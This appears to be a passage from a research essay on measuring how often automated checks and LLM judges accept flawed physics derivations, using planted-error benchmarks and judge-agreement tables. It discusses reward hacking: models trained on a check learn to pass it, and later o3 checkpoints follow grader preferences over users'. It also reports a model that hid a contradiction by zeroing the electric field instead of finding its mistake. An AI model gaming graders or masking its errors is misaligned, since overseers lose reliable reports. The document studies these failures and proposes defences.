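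The number of tests limits what anyone can conclude. If a scheme accepts none of 50 planted errors of one kind, its true rate of accepting such errors could still be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence). Testing six kinds of error this thoroughly takes 300 flawed derivations.

### Existing sets of annotated errors

Building such a set takes a lot of expert time, so existing sets are worth looking at. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five sets of long solutions with errors that experts confirmed or annotated. Two contain some physics. One has 95 questions from TheoremQA, which also covers mathematics, engineering and finance, and the other has 191 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology from GPQA. Each question comes with a correct solution, a flawed one and the number of the first wrong step.

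Recchia and colleagues found that recognising a flawed solution and naming its flaw are different skills. GPT-4o was about as good as the best models at recognising flawed solutions but much worse at naming the flaws. GPT-4 drafted the flawed solutions, and for the GPQA questions, specialists then modified most of the drafts so that the errors could fool someone with limited training, even with time to search the internet.

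Even the location of an error can be ambiguous. A model given both the correct and the flawed solution agreed with the annotators about the first error in 93% of the TheoremQA items but only 74% of the GPQA items. In another set, about computer code, some arguments reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons, and independent experts identified the annotated flaw in only 26% of those arguments.

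Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may differ from those models make naturally. Their experts also designed the GPQA flaws to lead to wrong answers, so that set can't measure how often a grader accepts bad reasoning behind a right answer. The set dates from March 2025, so newer models may have been trained on it.

In the more recent *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) asked models to check a colleague's worksheet for medical physics calculations, such as radiation doses and shielding thickness. Half of the 300 worksheets were correct, and the other half each contained one planted error. Nusrat used 20 further worksheets to test a single mistake, which was leaving out a correction for distance. These problems need the correction because the treatment machine's output is calibrated at a point slightly farther from the source than the patient's tumour. Leaving it out made the machine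 setting 3% to 6.5% too high.

| Judge | Planted errors accepted (main test) | Correct worksheets rejected (main test) | Missing correction accepted (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1% | 0% | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 1% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1% | 2% | 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10% | 3% | 16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17% | 5% | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 looks almost perfect in the main test, but it accepted 17 of the 20 worksheets that omitted the correction. It also left the correction out of all 20 of its own calculations. GPT-6 Luna included the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations but still accepted 16 worksheets that omitted it. The error is an omission, like step 9 in example B, and every number in the worksheet follows correctly from the formulas given.

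Nusrat chose this error after seeing the main results, so the last column shows that blind spots exist but not how common they are. That is still a good reason to report false acceptance separately for each kind of error.

The main test was also fairly easy. More than half of the planted errors changed the final result by over 20%. A program that did no physics and only flagged results outside the usual range caught 37% of the planted errors while rejecting 5% of the correct results. Such a program could not catch a factor-of-two error in an unfamiliar decay rate, because nobody knows the usual range for that rate.

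### From textbook problems to open ones

Rates measured on problems with known answers may not hold for open ones. The most obvious difference is that fewer derivations of open problems are correct. If 10% of derivations are correct instead of 60%, two independent passes of the same hypothetical check raise the probability that a derivation is correct to only 54%, rather than 94%.

The reverse problem appears where errors are rare. In Nusrat's study, GPT-6 Luna flagged 95% of wrong results and 12% of correct ones when it saw only the result. If 10 of every 1,000 calculations in a hospital were wrong, the model would flag nearly 130, and only 7% of those would contain a real mistake.

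A judge model's training data may also include the answers to textbook problems. Withholding the answer key doesn't make the grading blind if the model learned in training that the lifetime should contain 8π.

Automatic checks can also benefit from the known answer. In *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, software tested models' solutions against conservation laws and other relations, compared intermediate values, and changed the inputs to see whether the outputs responded correctly. The software gave no credit to 4.9% of the solutions that ran properly and had correct answers. Its false positive rate was 15.8%, mainly because of errors that none of the tests covered, such as a wrong final simplification. Such rates are rarely measured for physics checks, but these tests were written for each problem with the reference solution available. Someone writing tests for an open problem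 would have less information and would probably miss more errors.

The mix of errors can change too. PHYRD provides evidence of this from tasks that lie between textbook exercises and open problems. In its 63 "Reproduce" tasks, models derive published results. For its 43 "Discover" tasks, Zhang and colleagues changed an assumption or an object in a recent paper and asked for the consequences. The answers need not appear in the paper, but the team derived and checked them, so there is an answer key.

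PHYRD divides each problem into parts and marks each part right or wrong. A part counts as right only if its conclusions, the necessary derivation and the conditions of validity are all correct. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32 of the 43 Discover problems completely and Qwen3.7-Max solved 8. With tools, including computer algebra for most models, they solved 34 and 17.

Across five models, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67 when tools were available, but conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75. The two settings also differed in other ways, such as how long the models could work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a grading scheme accepts 5% of calculation errors and 40% of conceptual ones. For these two kinds together, it would accept 18% of the errors made without tools and 23% of those made with them, although the scheme is the same.

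Conceptual errors are hard to catch, as one by DeepSeek v4 Pro shows. The model had to classify cases in which three polynomials share roots. It found conditions under which every pair has a root in common, and concluded that all three share one. But polynomials with the roots {1, 1/2, 1/3}, {1, 1/4} and {1/2, 1/4} satisfy the conditions, and no root is common to all three. Computer algebra would confirm every condition without exposing the false conclusion.

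The Discover tasks are better than standard exercises for evaluating a grading scheme because their answers are new and they have a key. Errors on these tasks are more likely to resemble those on open problems, and judges are less likely to have memorised the results.

### Choosing open problems that allow checking

Another approach is to pick open problems whose solutions are easier to verify than to find. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 82 unsolved problems in *OpenProblemBench*, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. They favoured problems where a grader can inspect a decisive step of a proof, test a proposed counterexample or repeat an important calculation.

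Seven models attempted every problem. Four models then judged each attempt without a reference answer, as solved, partly solved or unsolved. GPT-6-Astra did best, with an average of 14.0% solved, and no other model exceeded 7.1%. These are the numbers of solutions that each judge accepted for five of the models:

| Solver | Judge: GPT-5.6-Sol | Judge: Kimi-K3 | Judge: GLM-5.3 | Judge: Qwen3.8-Max |
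|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Of all the judges, GPT-5.6-Sol graded the two OpenAI models (one of which is itself) most generously and every other model most strictly. It may favour reasoning that resembles its own. It may also be better at following difficult proofs and finding gaps in weak ones. The table can't show whether either explanation is right, because nobody knows which solutions are correct.

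All four judges accepted eight of Astra's solutions. Li and colleagues caution that judges may make the same errors and that their agreement does not show how often they accept wrong solutions. They recommend having experts review a sample without seeing the verdicts. The sample should include solutions accepted by all of the judges, by only some, and by none.

The choice of problems makes better checks possible. One problem asks for formulas that count certain patterns on graphs drawn on surfaces such as a Möbius strip. Kimi-K3 wrote a program and compared it with a second, brute-force program. The two agreed, but both used the same wrong convention. A mathematical identity that did not depend on the convention exposed the mistake.

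Checkable problems are not typical, however. Li and colleagues note that their requirement selected mathematically intensive physics and left out questions about modelling and interpreting experiments. A scheme that works well on these problems could do worse where the main difficulty is choosing the right theory.

### When models learn from the verdict

Error rates also change when a solver can respond to the grader. Suppose a model can revise its work each time it fails the earlier invented check, which passes 30% of wrong derivations, up to five attempts in all. If the derivation stays wrong and each version has a fresh 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Nearly every right derivation also passes eventually. A pass then raises the probability that the derivation is right from 60% to only 64%, compared with 83% when only one attempt is allowed.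 A grader therefore needs to know how many attempts came before the one being graded.

Training a model on the score has a more lasting effect. Of the 1,000 derivations in the example, 708 pass the first check, and 120 of those are wrong. Suppose that training rewards passes until the model writes only derivations like those 708. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 83%, but wrong derivations that pass also become more common, up from 120 to 169 in every 1,000. The check no longer rejects anything, so its false acceptance rate has risen from 30% to 100%.

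There is evidence that training can make a model pay more attention to its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues, describes a way to measure this. A model that adopts a code style after learning that its grader prefers it may be aiming for a higher grade, or it may assume that users want the same style. To separate these explanations, the method trains the model on documents stating that the grader wants one thing and users or developers want another. The team tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training, and found that later versions followed the grader's preference more.

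Although this work did not involve physics derivations, a model with that tendency might write whatever passes a known set of checks, and checks of dimensions, limits and signs are easy to learn.

Models can already remove contradictions without any such training. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* gives the example of a ball that slides along a horizontal rail and then around a curve into an electric field. A model misread the geometry and derived a negative value for the square of the ball's speed. It then removed the contradiction by setting the electric field to zero instead of looking for the mistake. After that change, checking the sign would not have caught the error, but comparing the model's assumptions with the question would have.

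The same study shows that training on physics checks can also help. The reward was weighted 40% on the automatic checks, 40% on whether the model had set up the problem correctly, and 20% on the final answer. On problems held out from training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 30.0% to 47.9%, compared with 32.8% when only the final answer counted. Some of the gain came from the format of the training examples. The reward included the final answer to catch errors that the checks missed, and 64.1% of attempts with entirely wrong answers still earned some credit from the checks. This safeguard would be unavailable for an open problem, which has no known answer to compare against.

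The best substitute is a check that isn't used in training or revision. In the invented example, an independent check with the original 98% and 30% rates would still raise the trained model's 83% to 94%. The check stops working once the model starts learning from it, so the grader should use it only for final verdicts and not report its results to the model.

Each new version of a model also needs a new measurement, preferably using errors from earlier versions' derivations that passed the checks. To find these errors, physicists have to re-examine a random sample of accepted derivations, including ones nobody has questioned.
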